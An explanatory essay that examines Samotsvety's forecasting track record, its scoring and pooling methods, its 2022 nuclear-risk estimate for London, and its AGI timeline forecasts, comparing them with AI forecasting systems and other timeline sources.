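# Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety on forecasting AI timelines and AI catastrophe

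## Checking who the forecasters are and how accurate they have been

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgment to estimate the probability of future events. Forecasters read the data and sometimes build a model, but they choose the final number themselves. Samotsvety, whose name is a Russian word for gemstones, is a small international group of such forecasters. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it, and between 2022 and 2024 its members published probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI and for an AI catastrophe. Many of those forecasts run decades ahead, so nobody can grade them yet. The usual reason for taking them seriously is how well the same people did on other questions.

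Yagudin runs Arb Research, a consultancy. Sempere was a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wrote a widely read monthly newsletter on forecasting, and later co-founded Sentinel, a non-profit that watches for emerging catastrophes such as pandemics and wars. Lifland works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The three first competed together on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The University of Maryland later took over the site and renamed it INFER. It then moved to the think tank RAND, which has since closed it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive preserves 298 scored questions from seven seasons.

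Alethios interviewed Sempere about forecasting, global risk and Sentinel in *Nuño Sempere*, an August 2025 episode of the Public Service Podcast. Sempere also appears on The Sentinel Podcast. The published episode lists of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, which Gus Docker hosts, include no episode with either Sempere or Yagudin.

### How a forecast gets its score

The Brier score is the standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Using the formula in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1.

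Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a merger closing by June and 30% to a government postponing an election. The merger closes and the election goes ahead on time. The penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for the first forecast and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 for the second, for an average of 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving 95% to something that doesn't happen adds a penalty of about 0.90, more than twenty times the penalty for the merger forecast.

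A raw Brier score is hard to interpret because some questions are much easier than others. INFER therefore ranked people by a relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster with the crowd on the same questions. If the crowd in the example had said 60% on the merger and 40% on the election, its Brier score would have been 0.16 on each. The forecaster's scores were lower by 0.12 and 0.07, so the relative scores are −0.12 and −0.07, with negative meaning better than the crowd.

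According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the score on a forecaster's profile is cumulative, so the example forecaster would stand at −0.19 rather than at the average. On the leaderboards, a person with a small edge on eighty questions can therefore outrank a person with a bigger edge on ten. Forecasters also chose which questions to answer. According to *Scoring Rules*, when forecasters have that choice, comparing their scores with a community's encourages them to forecast only where they think they know more than the community does. Sempere knows these problems well. In *Forecasting*, he lists among his minor works a piece on incentive problems in forecasting competitions.

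So a very negative relative score reflects some mixture of accuracy, effort and good choice of questions. All three are arguably part of being a good forecaster, but a reader of an AI forecast wants to know only about accuracy.

### The tournament results

Samotsvety reports that it placed first among teams in both of the first two seasons. Its figures for 2021 have changed since it first posted them, so the table includes both versions.

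| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | 0.850 |
| 2021, as posted in September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | 1.391 |
| 2021, as posted now | −3.259 | −0.889 | 2.370 |

Samotsvety gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that INFER kept scoring questions after the 2021 season ended on 31 December. It updated team rankings automatically whenever it scored a question, and some questions from 2021 took a long time to resolve. For example, one forecaster's RAND Forecasting Initiative record includes a question about visa applications, covering September 2021 to October 2022, that INFER scored only in late December 2022, three months after Samotsvety (2022) posted the earlier figures.

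Other scores changed too, which fits this explanation. The 2021 score for INFER's professional forecasters, whom the site invited and paid because of their track records, went from 0.064 to −0.267. The score for Molly Hickman, a Samotsvety member, went from −1.684 to −1.624. A change in Samotsvety's line-up may also have contributed, since the older version lists three individual placings for the season and the newer one lists four, one of them apparently Hickman's. But that could not have changed the professionals' score. The order at the top stayed the same, and the lead grew.

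The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in March 2022 that Samotsvety had won "by an absolutely obscene margin", being around twice as good as the next team. The margin was large, but the ratio means very little. A score of zero on this scale means matching the crowd, so the ratio depends on how close to the crowd the runner-up finished. By that ratio, Samotsvety was about fifteen times as good as its nearest rival in 2020 and less than four times as good in 2021, even though its lead was much bigger in 2021.

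In 2020, the site ranked 152 people, and the three founders individually finished 5th, 6th and 7th. In 2021, it ranked 397, and members of the group finished 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th. According to a Vox profile quoted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belonged to the group, and the gap between them and fifth place was bigger than the gap between fifth and tenth.

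Scores on Good Judgment Open, a separate public site, provide a second check. The company behind it grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015 and called its most accurate participants superforecasters. Yagudin's Brier score on the site is 0.185 against a median of 0.275. Sempere has 0.206 against 0.29, and Lifland 0.23 against 0.301. The site adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a forecast on a yes-or-no question can score as high as 2, and a constant 50% scores 0.5. A median of 0.275 is therefore much better than guessing. Twelve of the sixteen members list a score from this site, and all twelve beat the median, by 18% to 37%.

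Some of Samotsvety's success is surely luck. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns that counting someone's best rankings or top-ten finishes rewards overconfidence, because bold forecasts amplify good luck in the short run even though they lose in the long run. For example, Samotsvety's list of achievements includes ranking fourth on the betting site Insight Prediction in September 2022, which the group openly attributes to one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

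The INFER scores reflect more than one successful forecast, but fewer independent successes than the number of questions suggests. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Eli Lifland* page lists Lifland's results on twenty questions scored in January and February 2022. He beat the crowd on fourteen and did worse on six. His net score is about −1.23, where negative means better than the crowd. Four questions account for nearly three quarters of it: new export controls on Chinese chipmakers, job postings that ask for machine-learning skills, the share of AI news coverage about privacy and security, and whether Nvidia would complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. His losses were small, and the largest was 0.09, on a question about Chinese co-authors of American AI papers.

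The best answer to the luck objection is that the team won twice. One win picked out afterwards is weak evidence of skill, since every season has a winner. But the three founders had already won the previous season when they entered the 2021 season, and they won again against a field more than twice as large. Together with the Good Judgment Open scores, this makes skill a much better explanation than luck.

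### Who joined later

The group has grown from three people to sixteen. Most of the newer members already had forecasting track records when they joined. Hickman had come 8th in Foretell's first season, Jared Leibowich had placed first out of 7,000 in a Good Judgment competition on the news of 2021, and Juan Cambeiro had won a US government tournament on COVID-19. Eight of the sixteen are officially superforecasters, and none of those eight is a founder, although journalists and bloggers often call the whole group superforecasters.

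Recruiting people for their scores is sensible, but it makes those scores weaker evidence of skill. A group that recruits from the top of many leaderboards will get both skilled people and people who had a lucky year, and the lucky ones' later scores will drift back towards the average. This problem affects the members' combined list of trophies, at least those they won before joining, but not the founders' second win.

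Samotsvety's members were also selected for outlook. Lifland has acknowledged that the group tilts towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its chief concerns. Samotsvety published its nuclear forecasts on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, whose *Samotsvety Forecasting* topic page names Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland as the main founders. The tilt also shows in members' work, since Pablo Stafforini edits an encyclopedia of global priorities, and Gregory Lewis and Cambeiro came to the group from biosecurity.

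A shared worldview matters little for a question about Nvidia and Arm, because if it leads the members astray, they can see the error in their scores within months and correct it. On the risk of an AI takeover, sixteen people who read similar things and have similar friends could all be wrong in the same direction for a long time, with no scores to reveal the error.

### Where a short-range record runs out

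Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few months away. Lifland's twenty questions were mostly about the second half of 2021 or the end of a calendar year. The questions in the research that made superforecasters famous were similarly limited, generally covering events more than a month but less than a year away (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

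Several of Lifland's questions were about AI, such as how many AI papers would appear in six months or what percentage of corporate press releases about AI would mention ethics. Doing well on these doesn't necessarily show skill at forecasting AI timelines, because someone can be very good at extrapolating a count of papers and have no special insight into when a machine will do a scientist's job.

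Part of the group's edge may also come from updating their forecasts often. INFER told its users that the most accurate forecasters update more often than average. Under the later rules in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a forecaster's last forecast of each day counts, and scores accrue until the question closes or the forecaster quits it. These rules favor a person who reads the news every morning and adjusts over one who answers once and stops. Sam Glover's entry on the Samotsvety site says his Brier score worsened significantly after he became inactive in late 2021. Frequent updating does not help a long-range forecast, such as a probability for 2070 published once in a blog post, unless its author keeps revising it.

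Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. In October 2022 Samotsvety put 16% on Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.026, where lower is better. A sceptic who had said 3% would have scored 0.001. That difference is so small that one ordinary question about tech company revenue could reverse the order, and there are not enough similar wars to average it over. The group's estimate in March 2022 of about a 0.01% chance of a nuclear strike on London in the following month cannot be checked at all, because a forecast of 0.1% would have scored almost the same.

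A good record on short-term questions is still some reason to trust forecasters on long-term ones. People who repeatedly beat the crowd presumably weigh evidence well, and they have practice in telling a 5% chance from a 20% chance, which most commentators on AI lack. In the Vox profile, Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, praised the group for its accuracy and its commitment to grading itself, a practice he called "really rare institutionally".

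One of those self-assessments also shows how quickly the method gets difficult. In *Moore v. Harper*, the US Supreme Court considered whether state courts can overrule state legislatures on federal elections. A member gave an 81% chance that the Court would reject the legislators' theory but still overturn the North Carolina court's ruling. The Court rejected the theory and upheld the ruling. The member attributed the miss partly to a base rate (how often events of a given kind have happened before) that was not specific enough, rather than to bad luck. The Supreme Court has decided thousands of cases, and an experienced forecaster still picked the wrong ones for comparison. AI takeover has no past cases, so forecasters have to start from looser analogies.

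## Making individual forecasts and combining them

A nuclear attack on London has no past cases either, and the group has published how it estimated the risk of one. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) considered whether people should leave major cities. Eight forecasters, five from the group and three from outside it, gave estimates between 6 and 10 March. Their combined estimate of the risk of dying in London from a nuclear explosion in the next month was 24 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), with a range of 7 to 61. For someone with 50 years left to live, 24 micromorts is a loss of about ten hours of expected life, and the group did not recommend leaving.

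To get such a number, forecasters choose a question whose answer can later be checked, start from a base rate, break the event into steps and adjust for the case at hand. Then they discuss, combine their estimates and later review the forecasts they got wrong. Other good forecasters work similarly. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate entrant in a recent RAND tournament, describes starting with a base rate from historical data, then building models.

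### The London forecast, step by step

The London question would resolve as zero if no bomb fell. If one did, it would resolve as the share of Londoners killed, "subjectively down-weighted" by the share of reasonable people who had already left. This makes the number more useful to readers who would leave at the first bad sign, but it could not be resolved from public records. Forecasting sites have stricter rules for resolving questions. For example, the forecaster who goes by belikewater, one of the eight, later wrote *In Moore v. Harper, will the Supreme Court rule ...* for Good Judgment Open, and specified that the question would close as "No" if the Court did not decide the case in its 2022 term.

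Sempere estimated the base rate of a nuclear exchange with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n years, the rule puts its chance in the next year at 1/(n + 2). Sempere counted from 1953, so 69 years without a nuclear exchange give 1/71, which is 1.4% a year or 0.12% a month. Sempere halved the monthly figure to 0.059%, noting that the rule tends to overestimate. Counting from the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 would give 1/33 a year, more than twice as much, only because the period is shorter.

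The group then multiplied four probabilities:

- 0.067% for a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within the month
- 18% for a strike on central London, given an exchange
- 25% for a well-informed person failing to get out beforehand
- 78% for a person who was still there dying

The product is about 0.0024%, or 24 micromorts. Breaking the event into steps lets people see where they disagree, but errors in the same direction multiply. A forecaster who is too low by a factor of 1.5 on each of the first three steps ends up too low by a factor of 3.4.

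The researcher Luisa Rodríguez had put the chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange at 0.38% a year. The group thought this was too high for the years since the Cold War, but then raised its own estimate to 0.8% a year because of the invasion. It kept its estimate for the London step low, reasoning that each stage of escalation offers a chance to stop and that attacking a nuclear-armed country invites heavier retaliation.

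Some of the eight forecasters split the escalation to London into several stages, and others started with conventional fighting between Russia and NATO. The group also commissioned a check from Clay Graubard, who had followed the war more closely. His rough figures implied 1.3% a year for the first step.

### Why a nuclear expert's number was fifteen times higher

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear strategy researcher at the think tank New America who once worked on Senate approval of the New START arms treaty, reviewed the forecast and estimated about 370 micromorts.

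| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| London hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Informed people unable to leave beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Death of a person still there | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

The biggest gap concerns whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it starts. Scoblic pointed out that giving London an 18% chance of being hit means being 82% confident that the war would spare it, though strategists have argued over whether such a war can be controlled since the early Cold War. Russian doctrine also lists political centers among its targets. Yagudin and Sempere replied that a hard question need not have an answer near 50%. They listed four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe,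 and escalation to places like London. Someone who knew nothing would give each 25%, and the last is less likely than that because both sides want to keep their capitals. Scoblic answered that someone could just as well list several kinds of containment and make London look safer still. That seems right. Neither 25% nor 50% is a neutral starting point, because each depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes.

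The gap on evacuation came largely from a misunderstanding that a clearer question would mostly have avoided. Scoblic was thinking of people trying to flee along with everyone else after nuclear war had begun on the continent. The group meant readers who would leave earlier, for example by following a list of triggers drawn up by Robert Wiblin. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a much better chance, though he wondered how many would stay away for months.

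Yagudin and Sempere attributed the gap to evacuation and to Rodríguez's use of the arithmetic mean to combine estimates. The group's own pooling rule turns her 0.38% into 0.13%, and Scoblic conceded that this would lower his estimate a bit. But their explanation accounts for only part of the gap. The two sides differ by a factor of only 1.5 on the first step. If Scoblic adopted the group's evacuation figure, he would still be at about 130 micromorts, slightly above the highest of the eight forecasts (112.5). Most of the remaining gap comes from the disagreement about escalation.

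They also noted that the superforecasters' forecasts in Rodríguez's sample were about ten times lower than the experts'. This difference doesn't show which group is better calibrated. Scoblic quotes the nuclear scholar James Acton, who believes in probabilistic forecasting, as saying he can't estimate even the order of magnitude.

### How a base rate misled the group

Greg Justice, the member whose 81% forecast missed in *Moore v. Harper*, first noted that the Supreme Court reverses state courts in 76% of the cases it takes from them. That rate is plausible, since a major reason to take a case is to correct a mistake. Justice then went through the judges. Three conservatives seemed nearly certain to rule against the North Carolina court, so reversal needed only two votes from Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett. Justice treated the votes as independent and got 81%.

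Assuming that votes are independent can raise a forecast a lot. If each of the three had a 72% chance of ruling against the state court, the chance of at least two doing so would be 81% with independent votes, but 72% if they always voted together. In the end, all three voted the other way.

Samotsvety's *1-Year Post-mortem Analysis* (2023) checks whether a narrower base rate would have helped. The Court had upheld the lower court in 25% of closely divided cases, 22% of civil rights cases, and 17% of cases where the lower court's ruling was liberal. Only 41% of the Court's own decisions leaned liberal. These four rates average 26%, close to the 24% Justice had started from, and all the obvious alternatives would also have favored the wrong outcome.

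The case was unusual because a ruling against the state court would have been disruptive and would have required a clear line for when such courts go too far. The justices discussed at length how hard that line was to draw. They held that state courts may exercise "ordinary judicial review" over congressional election rules, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Moore v. Harper* reports, and drew no clear line. Justice could not easily have counted past cases with this feature, but could have gone below the base rate because of it. Instead, Justice raised the forecast from 76% to 81%. Justice partly blames the amount of research, which raised confidence even though little of it concerned how the judges would view this court's conduct.

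Justice argues that if forecasters could put every miss down to bad luck, no forecast could ever be wrong. Looking for the mistake is a good habit, but it can go too far. Events with a 19% chance should happen about one time in five, and forecasters who draw a lesson from every one of them will end up adjusting their forecasts in response to noise.

### Turning several forecasts into one

The group combines its members' forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. Each probability p becomes odds, o = p/(1 − p). For n forecasters:

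pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. Suppose five people give 3%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 91.5%.

| Forecast | Odds | Log of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.031 | −3.48 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| 30% | 0.429 | −0.85 |
| 91.5% | 10.765 | 2.38 |

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 30.9%, and the 91.5% forecast accounts for 18.3 of those points. The log odds average −1.11, which corresponds to odds of 0.331 and a probability of 24.9%. This is lower than the arithmetic mean because 3% is further from even odds on the log scale than 91.5% is, so the lowest forecast has more effect on the average. Removing the highest and lowest forecasts leaves 10%, 20% and 30%, which pool to 18.6%. The result falls because 91.5% was much further above these three than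 3% was below them.

Extreme forecasts affect the geometric mean of odds much more than the arithmetic mean. If the lowest forecaster said 0.03% instead of 3%, the arithmetic mean would fall only slightly, to 30.3%, while the geometric mean of odds would drop to 11.6%. A forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, under the convention that *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows, unless someone else had said 100%.

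### The case for the rule and the case against it

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling, provided they agree on how strongly the evidence should count. The arithmetic mean generally doesn't. The geometric mean also reflects the difference between forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million, which barely affects the arithmetic mean when anyone else says 10%.

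*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the opposing case. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling would fix the sum, but then the answer for one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others. The post also makes the more practical objections that one unreliable person with an absurdly low number can lower the result without limit, and that probabilities are what matter in weighing costs and benefits. If one of two equally credible experts says 10% and the other says one in a billion, a person deciding whether to take precautions should pay close attention to the 10%.

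A reply to the post offers a lottery as a counterexample. Nine people give a ticket a one in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which is far too high for a lottery ticket. But another comment describes nine people guessing the odds of catching a virus that contains some genetic sequence, while a tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus. Because the ten numbers are the same in both examples, no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both.

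The group's rule does fairly well on resolved questions. Across 847 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule, and lowered all three scores to between 0.116 and 0.122. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also found that the median generally beat the mean in human tournaments.

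These differences are small because the rules give nearly the same results unless forecasts are extreme, and most forecasts on ordinary questions are not. The London forecasts spanned six orders of magnitude, from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, and the tests are of little help in cases like that.

### What trimming discards

The group's rule gives 3.1 micromorts for London with all eight forecasts and 24 without the highest and lowest, so trimming raised the result almost eightfold. The lowest forecast was much more extreme than the highest. It was tens of thousands of times smaller than the next lowest, which was 7, while the highest was less than twice the next highest, which was 61. If the published range gives the ends of the remaining six forecasts, an arithmetic mean of all eight would have been between 26 and 53.

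Trimming removes outlying forecasts whether they are careless or well informed. The group was surely sensible to drop a forecast that put the chance of dying in a nuclear attack at one in ten billion, two weeks into a war in Europe. But when nobody can score the forecasts on a question, it is hard to know which kind of outlier the group has removed.

In October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) revised its new nuclear estimates a day after posting them because it had found an aggregation error. It noted that each forecast had a fairly large effect on the result because there were so few. By October 2024, Samotsvety no longer pooled everything. For ten-year catastrophe forecasts from seven members, it used the best single model where one existed and kept the geometric mean of odds for risks that called for more subjective judgment.

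### Why eight forecasters count for fewer than eight

Averaging forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel, except for the errors everyone shares. If all forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation r, then n of them are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones and sixteen are worth 1.9, and the figure stays below 2 however many people join. Given their shared outlook, the errors of Samotsvety's members could easily be that correlated, although nobody has measured this.

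The right pooling rule also depends on whether forecasters share information. Suppose two people each say 25%. If both relied on the same evidence, the combined forecast should be 25%, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the geometric mean of odds is exact in that case. If they both started at 50% and found separate evidence, combining the evidence gives 10%. If they both started at 10% instead, it gives 50%.

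Forecasters often account for having different evidence from one another by extremizing, which means multiplying their average log-odds by a number above 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites two 2014 studies in which extremizing improved tournament scores. The group's rule omits it, which is probably the better choice for people who talk to each other as much as they do.

### What AI forecasting systems add

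AI systems make these questions easier to study, because a developer can collect as many forecasts as the budget allows. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that combining ten forecasts was much better than using one, but how they were combined hardly mattered. The mean scored 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138. *ForecastBench* (2024) found a similarly small gap between the geometric mean and the median, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities.

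Combining forecasts helps more when the forecasters make different errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest general-purpose models make tightly correlated predictions. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, because its predictions differed more from the others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also links the benefit of a crowd to weakly correlated errors, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that evaluations of several agents report how much their evidence overlaps. Samotsvety's forecasts would be easier to judge if they came with the same information about its human forecasters' evidence.

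Combining forecasts can also make them less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a contest to predict the success of new ventures, groups rarely beat the best individual, and pairing the best human with the best model did worse than the model alone. Averaging dilutes the forecasts of anyone far more accurate than the others, but people usually can't identify that forecaster until the results come in.

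AI systems have caught up with top human forecasters quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found them well behind the experts. Extending the trend, Lu expected them to reach superforecaster level before May 2027. In Metaculus's comparison, a team of professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question in spring 2025. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the gap had almost closed a year later and was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Like most of Samotsvety's record, these results come from questions that resolve within months.

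## Forecasting when AGI will arrive

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive depend heavily on its definition. Samotsvety published two sets of forecasts, four months apart, that used different definitions.

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, requested the September 2022 forecasts. It defined AGI in economic terms, as AI systems that transform the world about as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labor would. Eleven Samotsvety members answered. After dropping the highest and lowest answers, the group gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers ranged from 10% to 70% for the 20-year question and from 45% to 80% for 2100.

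Lifland, who ran the survey, also pooled the forecasts of the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining. Their combined forecast was a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years and 77% by 2100. They thought AGI less likely within 20 years than the full group did, but slightly more likely by 2100. After trimming, each of their figures comes from only three people.

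The same survey gave 81% for transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Unlike the AGI questions, this one assumed no catastrophe would come first, which may account for some of the gap between 81% and the 73% for AGI.

### The Turing test version

The research group Epoch AI then asked for new numbers for a review of AI timelines. Members met on 21 January 2023, and Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, published the results. This time AGI would arrive when someone developed a system capable of passing an adversarial Turing test, which works as follows:

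1. Judges compare the AI with several human participants, called confederates.
2. The human standard is someone who answers general and specialist knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts.
3. The judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, and the confederates try in good faith to show that they are human.
4. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the confederates.

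With ten judges and three human confederates, the AI needs five judges who each find it more human than at least one confederate. If the judges couldn't tell the difference, each would do so three times out of four. An AI can therefore pass while seeming less human than most of the confederates. The hard part is the adversarial setting, because judges can target any remaining weaknesses.

A commenter called aogara objected that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that an AI that passed the test might have little economic effect because of regulation or cost. The commenter preferred measures such as economic growth, or the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of every earlier year. Sempere replied that GDP misses much of the value technology creates, such as Wikipedia's. Yagudin said the group had told forecasters to follow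 the definition "in spirit" and ignore edge cases. This makes the forecasts more meaningful but harder to score, since each forecaster had to decide what the spirit was.

### Eight forecasters, one by one

The labels are the group's own, and there is no F2.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | none |
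| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The group's usual geometric mean of odds gives 30%, 63% and 82% for the three fixed years, almost the same as the simple mean, because nobody gave an extreme answer. The choice of average matters a little more for the date by which the forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Six of the eight put it between 2034 and 2039, but F8 and F9 pull the mean to 2041, compared with a median of 2038.

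F1 and F6 have no 90% date because they thought there was a 10–20% chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI from ever arriving. The mean of 2164 excludes them, so it covers only the six people who thought AGI was at least 90% likely to arrive eventually.

Some of the answers look rough. F1's probability rose 29 points in two years, from 10% by 2028 to 39% by 2030, and then only 11 points over the next four. The group's 95% intervals are the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the members' answers, so they measure how much members disagreed, not how uncertain the arrival date is. The interval for the 90% date starts in 2008, fifteen years before the forecast.

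The group also thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, which would raise its estimate from 31% to about 37%.

### How much the new definition explains

In September the group had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Linear interpolation between its January figures for 2041 and 2050 gives a little over 50% for the same date. The group called its old figures "a bit lower", which understates a change of about 20 points.

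The new definition probably explains some of this. The economic version required AI to transform the world, while the Turing test version only required somebody to build a capable system. On the January figures, the probability reaches 32% in about 2031. For the definition to explain the whole change, the economic transformation would have to follow the test by about eleven years. A five-year delay would explain a bit under half of it. AI might also transform the economy before it could fool a determined judge. It seems a fair guess that the definition explains under half of the change, but the group never asked the same people both questions at the same time.

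Eight of the ten members credited in January had also forecast in September. In *#7* of their newsletter, van der Merwe and Stafforini treated the update as a real shortening of timelines. Stafforini had taken part in both exercises.

Samotsvety (2023) attributed the change to more time spent on the arguments, hands-on experience with new AI systems, and a move away from forecasts based on the historical record alone. Laplace's rule, which Sempere had used for nuclear war, shows how much that last reason could matter. After n years without an event, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of one in the next m years. AI research is usually said to have begun in 1956, so by 2022 there had been 66 years without AGI, and the rule gives a 20/87, or 23%, chance of AGI in the next 20 years. Some members still gave such methods substantial weight in January, but the group had moved towards imagining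 AI progress year by year, including possible slowdowns and a possible war over Taiwan.

AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier at about this time. Their median date for even odds was 2059 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* and Epoch's review. This makes it harder to attribute Samotsvety's change to wording alone.

### What happens when someone fits a curve

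David Atkinson of Epoch pooled the same eight forecasts differently, first fitting a gamma distribution, a curve often used for waiting times, to each forecaster's numbers to get a probability for every year. Atkinson then combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds.

The result was a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2043, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. The middle of the forecast barely changed, but the early and late ends changed more. The date by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving moved from 2164 to 2104, probably because a gamma curve always rises to 100%. The curve therefore can't represent F1 and F6's view that AGI might never arrive, and it reaches 90% well before the dates in the 2200s that some forecasters gave.

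At the early end, Atkinson's pooled curve reaches 10% in 2024, although none of the eight forecasters had reached 10% before 2025. This happened because the refit smooths each person's answers. The refit is useful for estimating probabilities for years nobody asked about, but where it conflicts with the forecasters' own numbers, their numbers are the better guide to what they believed.

Another commenter, EdoArad, noticed that the pooled probabilities form nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the waiting time, so each doubling of the wait adds roughly the same probability, about 16 percentage points on average. EdoArad argued that forecasters are about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which favors taking the geometric mean of their waiting times. Averaging the eight even-odds dates this way gives 2040.

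### What Epoch's top rating measured

Epoch AI compared five forecasts from explicit models with five based on judgment, and rated Samotsvety's highest in the second group. Eight staff members estimated how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this problem, and Epoch scaled and averaged their answers to get weights. Samotsvety received 40% of the total weight and Metaculus 23%.

The rating therefore measured how far eight Epoch staff members trusted the group. Epoch explained that most of them knew Samotsvety and Metaculus and thought highly of both as forecasters. That trust is reasonable given the group's short-range record, but nobody had checked an AGI forecast against an outcome. Five of the eight ranked Samotsvety first, two preferred the personal forecast of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and one preferred Metaculus. Epoch also had ties to the group. Samotsvety called Epoch's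 staff "our colleagues", and Yagudin commented on the review.

| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, simple mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |
| Samotsvety, Atkinson's curves | 28% | 59% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Cotra's biological model | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
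| Tom Davidson's historical model | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |

Cotra's model compares the computing power needed to train AGI with the computation done by brains and evolution, then estimates when companies could afford it. Davidson's starts from Laplace's rule but rejects its assumption that the first attempt at AGI had a 50% chance of success. Epoch's review includes the table's figures for these and the other sources, although the sources don't all define AGI the same way.

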